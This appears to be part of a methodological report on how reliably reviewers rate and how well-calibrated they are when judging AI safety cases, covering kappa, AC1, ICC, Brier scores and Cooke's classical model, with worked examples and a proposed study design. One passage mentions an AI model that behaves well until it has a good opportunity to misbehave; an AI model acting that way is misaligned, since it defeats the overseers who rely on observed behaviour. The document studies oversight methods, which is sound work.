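Two reviewers can agree on most claims by chance. If neither opens the safety case, and each rates a random 90% of its claims "adequate" and the rest "inadequate", both will say "adequate" for about 81% of the claims and "inadequate" for about 1%, so they will agree on about 82%. Chance agreement also depends on the number of grades. Reviewers who pick grades at random, with each grade equally likely, agree half the time on a two-grade scale and a fifth of the time on a five-grade scale.

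Statisticians therefore try to correct for the agreement that guessing would produce. Their methods, and most of the evidence about those methods, come from medicine, psychology and text labelling. None of the studies below measured agreement on the claims of an AI safety case.

### Twenty claims and two reviewers

In this invented example, reviewers A and B each grade the evidence for the same twenty claims.

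| | B: weak | B: moderate | B: strong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: weak | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| A: moderate | 1 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| A: strong | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 5 | 9 | 6 | 20 |

They agree on 4 + 6 + 4 = 14 claims, or 70%. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, compares this with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

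A calls 30% of the claims weak and B calls 25% weak. If their grades were unrelated, both would call 30% × 25% = 7.5% of the claims weak. The same calculation gives 20.25% for "moderate" and 7.5% for "strong", so chance agreement is 35.25%. The reviewers actually agreed on 70% of the claims, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.3525) / (1 − 0.3525), or 0.54. This means they achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

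Plain kappa counts "weak" against "strong" as the same disagreement as "weak" against "moderate". *Weighted kappa* gives partial credit for near misses, which suits ordered grades. With linear weights on this scale, a one-grade disagreement gets half credit and a two-grade disagreement gets none. Observed agreement rises to 0.85 and chance agreement to 0.60, so weighted kappa is 0.625. With quadratic weights, a one-grade disagreement gets three-quarters credit, and weighted kappa is 0.73.

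The same twenty pairs of grades thus give 0.70, 0.54, 0.625 and 0.73. Many researchers describe such figures with bands that Landis and Koch published in 1977, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Here the choice of weights determines whether the reviewers' agreement counts as moderate or substantial. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch themselves acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary. The weights also assume distances between grades, which an ordinal scale doesn't define. Organisers should therefore choose the weights before they see any ratings, and publish the full table.

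### More reviewers, missing grades and numerical ratings

*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Analysts can use it with any number of reviewers, with ordered or unordered grades, and when some ratings are missing. For two raters with complete, unordered data, alpha is close to Cohen's kappa but not identical, because it pools the two reviewers' grades to estimate chance disagreement and adjusts for small samples. On the twenty claims, alpha is 0.55. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide for researchers who label text, calls the two measures equivalent for such data.

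Alpha would suit a scale with a "can't judge" option because analysts can treat those answers as missing. But if reviewers use the option mainly on difficult claims, alpha will measure their agreement on the easy ones.

The *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) is the usual measure of agreement for numerical ratings such as probabilities. It is the share of the total variance in the ratings that comes from differences between the claims, rather than from differences between reviewers or random error. The single-rater ICC measures how reliably one reviewer's rating distinguishes claims, and the average-rater ICC does the same for the mean rating of *k* reviewers.

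Analysts also have to decide whether a constant difference between reviewers matters. Suppose reviewer A rates five claims 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 out of 10, and reviewer B rates them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. They never give the same rating, so their percentage agreement is zero. The ICC for *consistency* is 1, because B is always one point stricter. The ICC for *agreement* is 0.83, because it counts that difference. Consistency is enough for a developer choosing which claim to strengthen first, because both reviewers rank the claims in the same order. But a regulator who requires a 7 needs agreement, since A would pass two claims and B only one.

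| Measure | Where it fits |
|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Any fixed set of grades, beside a measure that corrects for chance |
| Cohen's kappa | Two reviewers, unordered grades |
| Weighted kappa | Two reviewers, ordered grades |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more reviewers, any type of scale, missing ratings |
| ICC, single rater | Numerical ratings, when one reviewer's rating will inform the decision |
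| ICC, average of *k* raters | Numerical ratings, when the panel's mean will inform the decision |

### When nearly every claim gets the same grade

Grades in safety case reviews often cluster at one end of the scale. METR, for example, agreed or mostly agreed with all eight of Anthropic's claims about routes to sabotage. With such data, kappa can be low even when reviewers agree on most grades.

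Suppose two reviewers each find 19 of 20 claims adequate and one inadequate, but object to different claims. They agree on 18 claims, or 90%. Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa is −0.05. If each had instead found ten claims adequate and ten inadequate, and they had still agreed on 18, chance agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.8.

The statistician Kilem Gwet designed a coefficient called AC1 for this problem. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two grades, the estimate is 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of claims that receive the first grade. In the lopsided example, this is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, and AC1 is 0.89. Gwet objects that kappa's estimate is calculated as if every rating were a guess, when raters guess only if they are uncertain. AC2 is the version for ordered grades.

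*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) found the same pattern in interviews with psychiatric patients. One pair of interviewers assessed ten patients for dependent personality disorder. Both said "no" for nine and disagreed about the tenth. Agreement was 90%, kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.89. The paper recommends AC1, and Gwet is one of its authors.

Other statisticians think kappa's low values are informative. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) quotes Kraemer and colleagues, who hold that high reliability is very hard to achieve when the subjects are nearly all alike. In the invented example, the two reviewers never agreed on which claim was inadequate, so a decision-maker learns very little from them about where the problems are. An AC1 of 0.89 hides this. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a related warning by Vach and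 Gerke that AC1 replaces kappa's model of chance rather than giving a better estimate of the same quantity.

*Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that gives AC1 some support. More than 300 people judged online which of several bars was longest. The researchers knew the right answers and had made the two longest bars the only plausible choices. People who guess between two bars agree on the wrong one as often as on the right one, so the researchers could estimate chance agreement by doubling the number of agreements on the wrong bar. They then grouped the ratings into 384 sessions of 100 pairs and compared seven measures with the "true" reliability, meaning agreement minus chance agreement.

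Percentage agreement predicted true reliability best, although it was 13 percentage points too high on average. AC1 was the second-best predictor and came closest to the true values. Kappa and alpha were about 31 points too low. When 99% of the correct answers fell in one category, kappa averaged 0.04 although true reliability averaged 0.56.

Judging bars is much simpler than judging a safety argument, and Zhao and colleagues call for replications. Zhao and colleagues' definition of reliability also leaves out whether raters can pick out the unusual cases, which matters to Kraemer and colleagues. For safety-case reviews, organisers can report percentage agreement, kappa and AC1 together, along with how often reviewers who gave the rare grade gave it to the same claim. They should not use the Landis and Koch bands for AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological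 studies* warns that the bands were made for kappa and that the two coefficients aren't comparable.

### What averaging can gain

If reviewers' errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and a panel's average will be more reliable than a single rating. Let *V* be the variance of the claims' true scores and *E* the variance of one reviewer's errors. The reliability of a single rating is *r* = *V* / (*V* + *E*). Averaging *k* independent ratings leaves *V* unchanged and divides *E* by *k*, so the reliability of the average is *R* = *V* / (*V* + *E*/*k*). Rewriting this in terms of *r* gives the Spearman-Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

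*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

In the medical study *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) collected 288 answers to questions from fictional diabetes patients. A chatbot built on GPT-5.1 wrote half of the answers and six senior clinicians wrote the rest. Three of the clinicians rated each answer on six five-point scales without knowing who had written it, and nobody rated their own.

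For overall quality, the single-rater ICC was 0.272. For the average of three raters, the formula predicts 3 × 0.272 / (1 + 2 × 0.272), or about 0.528. Guo and colleagues report 0.529, which matches to within rounding. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test whether the clinicians' errors were independent, because both figures come from the same variances.

A panel would need about eleven such raters to reach a reliability of 0.8. For clinical accuracy, the scale most like a judgement about safety evidence, the single-rater ICC was only 0.087, and a panel would need about 42 raters for the same reliability. Every rater had more than ten years of practice, so experience did not guarantee agreement.

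Reliability also depends on how much the rated items differ. The chatbot's answers averaged 4.37 and the clinicians' averaged 3.58, so part of the raters' agreement came from the difference in quality between the two sets. Among the chatbot's answers alone, the single-rater ICC fell to 0.154, and among the clinicians' alone it fell to 0.045. A panel would need about 85 raters to rank the clinicians' answers with a reliability of 0.8. Similarly, reviewers might reliably separate a careful safety case from a careless one but be unable to reliably rank three careful ones.

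Averaging does not remove errors that reviewers share. If they all rely on the same misleading summary from the developer, they will all rate the claim too high, and adding reviewers will not bring the average down. The ICC can't detect these errors either, because it treats a rise in every reviewer's rating of one claim as a real difference between claims.

### Agreement on AI risk ratings

In *FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), 42 participants listed possible harms of applications based on language models, with or without the paper's tool for foreseeing such harms. Seven raters with experience in responsible AI then judged the harms, with three raters for each harm. They rated how far they agreed that the harm was likely and that it would be severe, using a four-point scale. The average weighted kappa between pairs of raters was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, barely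 better than chance.

These figures are a poor guide to safety-case reviews. The raters saw details of the application and a short description of who might be harmed and how, but they had no body of evidence to weigh. They also had no shared definition of "severe" harm in terms of money or injuries.

More recent studies of narrower tasks report much higher agreement. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two professionals familiar with mobile apps judged whether each output from an AI agent operating a phone was safe, unsafe or a failure of ability. On 198 outputs, the 95% confidence interval for kappa was 0.69 to 0.85. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people assessed security threats to a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. They answered 21 set questions about each threat, and the researchers calculated a severity band from the answers. Pairs of participants reached the same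 band 92% of the time. That figure is not corrected for chance, and people can reach the same band through different answers, but it suggests that breaking a severity judgement into smaller questions can help reviewers agree.

*Fidelity Probes for Specification--Code Alignment* (2026) reports both high and low agreement between reviewers. The researchers used an AI system to find mismatches between software and its written specification. Three reviewers judged whether the system's test questions were relevant and reached a kappa of 0.77. Five reviewers judged whether 18 of its findings were genuine and agreed 61% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.13. These five disagreed about which behaviour a modernised specification should keep.

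Small samples make many such figures unstable. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored the readiness of seven AI governance mechanisms on a four-point scale. They agreed on five and differed by one grade on two, giving a weighted kappa of 0.74. Agreement on one more would have raised it to 0.87. The paper discloses this and reports the raw counts beside the coefficient.

Ratings of whole safety policies involve far more judgements. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria, with total scores ranging from 8% to 34%. They acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement, and they published the reasoning and supporting quotations for all 780 scores. Critics can therefore dispute any score, but a second team would need to score the same policies independently to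 show whether the results are repeatable.

### Scatter, strictness and change over time

Two reviewers can disagree because their ratings scatter at random, because one is always stricter, or because they apply different standards to certain kinds of claim. Adding reviewers will reduce random scatter. Organisers can measure a difference in strictness if all the reviewers rate the same claims, and training with shared examples may reduce it. If reviewers apply different standards, averaging their ratings gives a figure that may represent nobody's view. The test pilots who rated an abruptly rolling aircraft 4 or 7 were applying different standards, as were the mental-health specialists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026).

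Strictness causes more trouble when different people review different cases. If one panel rates every case, a strict member lowers all the ratings equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. If a strict reviewer gets one developer's case and a lenient reviewer gets another's, nobody can tell whether a difference in ratings comes from the reviewers or from the quality of the cases.

A reviewer can be consistent over time and still disagree with everyone else. For example, one who always doubts evidence from companies may give identical grades a month apart. But a reviewer whose own grades change, as those of Cyra and Górski's students did, can't agree reliably with anyone. If reviewers disagree with each other much more than with their earlier selves, organisers should look for differences in standards. If both kinds of disagreement are equally large, the scale or the instructions are probably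 too vague.

### Why agreement does not show that ratings are right

The bar-judging experiment shows that people can agree on a wrong answer. At the hardest level, the two longest bars differed by one pixel, and pairs of raters agreed 52% of the time. More than a third of those agreements were on the wrong bar.

Safety claims can't be measured directly, but researchers can sometimes compare expert ratings with events. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared a ranking of security risks that experts had compiled for OWASP, a software security nonprofit, with one based on recorded incidents. The weighted kappa between the two rankings was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The experts may have been wrong, but incident records also miss attacks that nobody noticed or reported, and the interval is too wide to support a firm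 conclusion.

James notes that oversimplified or biased guidelines can also raise agreement without improving the ratings. If a scale asked only whether a safety case has a section on sandbagging, reviewers would agree almost perfectly, but their ratings wouldn't show whether the section is any good. Discussion can also raise agreement. It brought Diemert and colleagues close to full agreement on their interview labels, but only the figure from before they talked shows how well two people agree when they work separately.

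A narrow spread can come from the response format. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts' estimates varied much less for probabilities than for quantities such as the number of attackers. One suggested reason is that a probability cannot go above 100%. The paper also warns that all the experts might be far from the true value.

### A reliability study for safety-case ratings

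The following is a proposal that nobody has tried. Eight reviewers each rate the same 40 claims, taken from several real safety cases and risk reports. Each claim comes with its definitions and the evidence for it, so a reviewer can judge it in about an hour. The reviewers should resemble the people who will do the job in practice, and should not see each other's ratings or discuss the claims until everyone has finished.

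The organisers should include claims of varied quality, or lopsided grades will lower kappa. But adding absurdly weak claims would inflate the results, as the gap between chatbot and clinician answers did in the diabetes study. Real claims that earlier reviewers graded differently are a better source of variety.

The number of claims follows from the precision the organisers want. For a single-rater ICC of *r*, with *k* reviewers and *n* claims, a 95% confidence interval extends on either side by roughly

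1.96 × √[2(1 − *r*)²(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)² / (*k*(*k* − 1)*n*)]

For the diabetes study this gives 0.075, or an interval from 0.197 to 0.347. Guo and colleagues reported 0.193 to 0.342, so the approximation works well there. If *r* is about 0.3, an interval of 0.15 on either side requires these numbers:

| Reviewers | Claims needed | Ratings in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 142 | 284 |
| 3 | 72 | 216 |
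| 5 | 41 | 205 |
| 8 | 29 | 232 |
| 12 | 24 | 288 |

Five reviewers would need the fewest ratings, but the formula ignores differences in strictness, which are hard to estimate from a handful of people. Eight reviewers are a reasonable compromise, and with 40 claims they narrow the interval to about 0.13 on either side. Many published studies set an easier target. *Feasibility, coverage, and inter-rater reliability of the assessment of therapeutic interaction*, a study of a rehabilitation robot, calculated that two raters needed 27 observations to distinguish an ICC of 0.60 from one of 0.20. That is enough to rule out very poor reliability, but too few to estimate reliability precisely.

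About six weeks later, each reviewer rates 15 of the claims again without access to their earlier grades. In ten of them, the organisers change only the company and model names, to test whether reviewers repeat their own grades. They remove a crucial test result from the other five. If the grades for those five don't fall, the ratings are not valid. Reviewers may still recognise some claims, but they can't safely repeat an old grade because the evidence may have changed.

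If eight reviewers each rate ten unchanged claims a second time, they produce 80 pairs of ratings, which is enough to describe the group's consistency but not an individual's. A reviewer who gives the same grade for 7 of the 10 claims could have a true repeat rate of anywhere from about 40% to 90%. Each reviewer would rate 55 claims in total, which would take about seven working days at an hour per claim.

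Before the study starts, the organisers should publish the coefficient and weights they will use and the level of agreement they would accept. Afterwards they should release every grade, with confidence intervals and each reviewer's average. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, already recommends that developers report how far human graders agreed. Developers could do the same for the reviewers of their safety cases.

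## Checking whether confidence matches accuracy

Reviewers can agree on a rating and all be wrong, so organisers also need to compare stated confidence with what turns out to be true. This requires claims with known answers, and safety cases contain few of them. The scoring methods come from weather forecasting and risk analysis, where answers are easier to get, and almost all the evidence about these methods comes from outside AI.

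### Scoring ten claims

The *Brier score* for one claim is the squared difference between the reviewer's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A reviewer's overall score is the average across all claims. Lower scores are better, and a reviewer who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In this invented example, two reviewers rate the same ten claims, five of which turn out to be true. Each reviewer judges five claims probably true and five probably false, and is right about four in each group, or eight out of ten overall. Reviewer A always puts the probability that a claim is true at 80% or 20%, while reviewer B always puts it at 99% or 1%.

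| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on each of the eight claims they got right | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| Score on each of the two claims they got wrong | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Average over ten claims | 0.16 | 0.196 |

B does slightly better than A on the eight correct claims but loses much more on the two mistakes. A is calibrated, since 80% of the claims A rated at 80% were true. The same share of B's claims were true, but B rated them at 99%.

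*Resolution* measures how well a reviewer separates true claims from false ones, regardless of the probabilities they assign. A and B have the same resolution. A third reviewer who always answers 50% would be calibrated but have no resolution. B has better resolution than this reviewer despite much worse calibration.

The Brier score combines the two properties:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

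Here uncertainty is 0.25, the score of someone who knows only that half the claims are true. Resolution is 0.09, the square of the gap between 80% (or 20%) and the overall 50%. Calibration error is zero for A and about 0.036 for B, the square of the gap between 99% and 80%.

A good total can therefore hide poor calibration. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, imagines two forecasters who each predict rain on 1,000 days. Each gives a 5% chance to 100 days, 15% to another 100, and so on up to 95%. For the first forecaster, rain falls exactly as often as predicted. For the second, it never rains on days rated below 50% and always rains on the others. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but has a better Brier score, about 0.08 against 0.17 for the first.

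Cooke concludes that analysts should not judge experts by adding up their scores on individual questions. But a decision-maker who had the second forecaster's record would prefer that forecaster, and would treat every 55% as a certainty. Without the record, the same 55% would be very misleading. Few safety-case reviewers have such a record, so organisers should report calibration and resolution separately.

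### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed the *classical model* in the late 1980s to score experts and weight their answers. Analysts have since used it for nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and food-borne disease. Experts answer target questions, which matter to the decision, and seed questions, which come from the same field and have answers the analysts know or will soon learn.

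Each question asks for a quantity, and the expert answers with a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should see a 5% chance that the true value is below the low one, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

The analyst then counts how many true values fell in each interval and calculates

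2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

where *N* is the number of seed questions, *s* is the share of true values in an interval, *p* is the interval's stated probability, and Σ means adding up the four results. The analyst compares this with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The *calibration score* is the resulting p-value, which is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. These invented experts each answered ten seed questions.

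| Expert | Below low value | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

An expert could avoid surprises by making every interval very wide. If all ten true values fell between the expert's low and high values, five on each side of the middle, the calibration score would still be 0.55. The model therefore also has an *information score*, which rewards narrow intervals. Its formula is Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*), where *r* is the share of the possible range that an interval covers. Suppose the question is what an AI model will score on a test, and the possible range is 0 to 100. An expert who answers 20, 50 and 80 has an information score of 0.23, and one who answers 45, 50 and 55 has a score of 1.76.

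Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their average information score. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. Suppose A, B and C have information scores of 0.8, 1.2 and 2.0, and the cut-off is 0.05. A gets 85% of the weight, B gets 15% and C gets none. C's narrow intervals don't help, because calibration scores can differ by a factor of hundreds while information scores differ much less.

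The analyst finally averages the experts' whole probability distributions using these weights. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) warn against averaging the low and high values directly. If one expert's interval is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, that method gives 5 to 6, which neither expert believes.

### What a few seed questions can show

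Ten seed questions are too few to identify overconfident experts reliably. Cooke calculated the results for a severely overconfident expert, whose 90% intervals contain the true value only 60% of the time. This expert has a 54% chance of a calibration score below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejection, with ten seeds and a 36% chance with five. The same expert would outscore a perfectly calibrated one 14% of the time with ten seeds and 24% of the time with five.

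Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, criticised weighting experts by their performance. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), they considered ten seed questions too few to establish whether an expert is calibrated, and said detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Cooke (2015) replied under the same title that their evaluation had ignored extensive public data on how experts perform.

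Detecting small differences in calibration takes very large samples, but the differences between experts are often huge. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies in which the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's. Cooke and colleagues found that about three-quarters of 530 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. Ten questions may be enough to identify the worst of these experts, but not to reliably rank two good ones.

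Reviewers who give probabilities for yes-or-no claims are no easier to test. If a calibrated reviewer rates 20 claims at 80%, they will get 13 to 19 of them right 96% of the time. An overconfident reviewer who is right only 65% of the time would also get 13 to 19 right about 60% of the time.

Seed questions also provide less information if one event can affect many answers. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) gives the example of a worldwide surge in political violence that no expert expected. If the seeds ask about attacks in eight regions, every expert's estimates will be too low for most of them, and the standard test will count one surprise as eight. In Calleo's simulations, the test rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%.

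Calleo estimated that 21 seed questions in a study of political violence were worth about 11 independent ones, as were 20 in a study of oil and growth. Correcting for this raised one oil expert's score from 0.011 to 0.107 but did not change the overall verdict on any panel. The size of the correction depends on assumptions about how the questions are related, and under other assumptions the 21 questions were worth between 8 and 15.

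### Whether skill on seed questions carries over

In early comparisons, the classical model's weighted forecasts scored higher than a simple average in 44 of 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the researchers used the same questions to set the weights and to test them, and judged the results by the model's own scoring formula.

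A fairer test is to set the weights on some seed questions and score the forecasts on the rest. In 2008 Robert Clemen did this, leaving out one question at a time, and found that performance weighting beat equal weighting in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke object that this method is biased. They imagine one expert who gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another who gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, the experts deserve equal weight. But if the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. A missing head also gets only 32%, because the forecast always shifts towards the expert who was worse on the missing question.

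Later tests held out larger groups of questions. Colson and Cooke used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights, tried every possible split, and found that performance weighting did better in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weighting did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, a result this strong would occur about twice in ten million times.

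Performance weighting had the better combined score because its forecasts were narrower. On new questions, its average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. Cooke and colleagues consider this a small sacrifice for much more informative forecasts. In a safety decision, an interval that is too narrow may do more harm than one that is too wide, so equal weighting could be the better choice even where its combined score is worse. The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets, analysts calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 of the 16 seed questions. Eight of the 20 experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them, that weight ranged from zero to 100%.

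Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts are due to luck. They shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average calibration score would rank in the top 5% of its shuffled versions in about two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. They estimate that luck might explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies, where the weights would add nothing.

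This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better at seed questions, but not that they are better at the target questions, whose answers analysts rarely learn. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the results might not extend to the target questions if the differences between experts arise from something specific to the seeds. Organisers can only reduce this risk by choosing seeds that closely resemble the targets.

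### Known aircraft, reference cases and planted flaws

Flight-test engineers have a simpler check. Bailey and colleagues recommend that pilots "calibrate" themselves to a simulator by using it to fly an aircraft they already know from experience. If the aircraft feels unusually sluggish, the simulator is probably responsible, and the pilot can allow for this when rating a new design. This shows how the test setting affects a judgement. It is calibration in a looser sense than Cooke's, because it doesn't compare stated confidence with how often the pilot is right.

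A safety-case reviewer could use a *reference case* in a similar way. Organisers would give every reviewer the same older case, which experienced assessors have already studied in detail, and compare the ratings before anyone sees the new case. A reviewer who is much stricter than the others would find out in time to discuss why. DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro could be used, because Barrett and colleagues have published 20 defeaters for it. New reviewers could look for defeaters before they read that list. But the list is one team's opinion, so a reviewer who finds a defeater that isn't on it may be right.

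Planted flaws provide firmer answers. The organisers take a sound argument, make a copy and damage one step. For example, they could:

- treat nine tests of the same skill as nine independent results
- delete a test result that the conclusion needs
- change "a few research teams" in the evidence to "the whole company" in the conclusion.

Each reviewer sees some damaged steps and some intact ones, and gives a probability that each step is sound. The organisers already know which steps are damaged, so they can calculate Brier scores and check calibration immediately.

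The intact steps are essential because a reviewer who objects to every step will find every planted flaw. Suppose there are 20 damaged and 20 intact steps. One reviewer flags 15 damaged steps and 3 intact ones. Another flags 18 damaged steps and 14 intact ones. The second reviewer finds more flaws, but 44% of the steps they flag are intact, compared with 17% for the first.

Such a test only measures how well reviewers find flaws that the organisers thought of. A real safety case may be seriously flawed because it omits a threat that nobody has imagined. A reviewer who scores well may therefore still miss something important, though a low score is a good reason to look for someone else.

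### Why the main claim rarely gets an answer

Strigini (2004), in *Formalism and judgement in assurance cases*, argues that an expert's judgement deserves trust only if there is a convincing reason for it, such as relevant experience and a record of accuracy in similar circumstances. He writes that assurance cases seldom give such a reason and that many could not. Experts can't build a record of accuracy from the top claims of safety cases, because those claims usually concern rare disasters.

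Suppose a reviewer is 80% confident that a system has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and thinks the chance is 10% otherwise. A year without a catastrophe is very likely in both cases, so it should raise the reviewer's confidence only to about 82%. Five such years would raise it to 87%, but developers usually replace an AI model long before then. An assessor relying only on years without a catastrophe would need about 300 of them to show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance is below 1%.

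METR's confidence in Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 rested partly on a few weeks without apparent problems. This is reasonable evidence against harms that would happen often and be noticed quickly, but much weaker evidence against a rare catastrophe or a model that behaves well until it has a good opportunity to misbehave.

If a developer claims that the risk of a disaster is 1% and the disaster happens, the claim may still have been correct. Checking its accuracy would require a large number of similar claims, and most frontier systems are too new and too different from each other to provide them.

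### Seed questions for AI safety cases

People do find out whether the smaller claims in a safety case are true, often within weeks. The following questions are examples, and nobody has tested how well a reviewer's performance on them predicts performance on the main claim.

| Seed question | What a good answer requires |
|---|---|
| What will the developer's next model score on the same stealth tests? | Knowledge of how fast models are improving |
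| How many ways around the safeguards will an outside red team find in ten days? | Judgement about how robust the safeguards are |
| What score will a second team get when it repeats a reported test? | An eye for fragile methods and lucky results |
| How much will the score rise if the model gets better tools? | Judgement about how far test results apply to deployment |

Organisers don't always have to wait for the answers to the questions they put to reviewers. A developer may already have unpublished results that it can give to the organisers under seal. The organisers should choose the questions themselves, since a developer could pick ones that favour the reviewers it likes.

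Cooke and colleagues report that analysts often spend more time agreeing on the best set of seed questions than thinking up candidates. They also find that this work makes the target questions clearer, because seed and target questions must both describe something measurable in principle. If a reviewer can't think of any observation that bears on a claim such as "the model lacks stealth", there is a problem with the claim.

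Twenty seed questions about the next model's scores all depend on how capable that model is, so an unexpectedly capable one would make every reviewer wrong in the same direction. Calleo calculates that if every pair of seed questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, the whole set is worth no more than about 15 independent questions, however large it is. Organisers should therefore mix questions about different developers, safeguards and kinds of test. They should also treat near-duplicates as one question, as Barrett and colleagues did with nine of DeepMind's awareness tests.

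How well the skill transfers probably depends on the claim. Predicting test scores is similar to judging a narrow claim such as "the model does worse than humans on these tasks", but much less similar to judging whether those tasks reveal what the model could do inside a company. The studies of the classical model don't settle this, because they tested experts on seed questions of the same general kind as those used to set the weights. The last question in the table is closest to the judgement that matters, so organisers should include several like it.

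Poor results are more informative than good ones. If only half the replicated scores fall within a reviewer's 90% intervals, that reviewer should not be 95% confident about deployment. An excellent record is evidence only that a reviewer is not overconfident about tests, so they could still be overconfident about deployment.

### The record of AI experts

Forecasts about AI progress can provide a track record faster than safety cases can. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting website. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023.

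A panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and successful forecasters makes predictions every month, which analysts can score once they know the outcomes. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel forecast how AI would affect AI research, because some experts believe that AI-driven improvements will lead to an explosion of capabilities. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both experts and highly accurate forecasters raised their expectations of AI's overall impact within nine months.

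This revision suggests that the panel came to see its earlier expectations as too low, but it doesn't by itself show poor calibration. Experts who gave wide ranges may have included the larger impact in them. Revising a forecast upwards once is a sensible response to news. If experts had to revise upwards every year, they could have predicted the direction, and their earlier forecasts would have been too low.

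Forecasts that are too low would matter for inability arguments like DeepMind's, because reviewers who underestimate progress will trust such an argument for too long and schedule its next review too late. However, the institute's panel was predicting future systems, whereas a safety-case reviewer usually assesses an existing system that has test results. The panel's record will therefore be a better guide to how well reviewers can predict how long a case will remain valid than to how well they can judge its current validity.

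### Calibration training

In calibration training, people usually answer many questions with probabilities and then see the correct answers. Someone who learns that their "90%" answers are right only 70% of the time can lower their confidence. To help safety-case reviewers, the improvement has to last until the next review and carry over from practice questions to arguments about AI systems.

Strigini reports that psychologists have found serious mistakes even among people trained in probabilistic reasoning, when they relied on intuition instead of explicit calculation. He also reports that people seem to judge probabilities much better when a question asks them to count events. An organiser could therefore ask, "Out of 100 claims with evidence like this, how many would turn out to be false?" Reviewers wouldn't need to remember a training course to benefit from this wording.

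Organisers who train reviewers can measure the effect by comparing them with an untrained group. Both groups would answer new seed questions, including some about replications and red-team results, immediately after the course and again six months later. If the trained group does better only on general-knowledge questions, the skill has not transferred to safety questions. If its advantage disappears after six months, reviewers will need fresh practice before each new case.

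## Specialists and untrained evaluators

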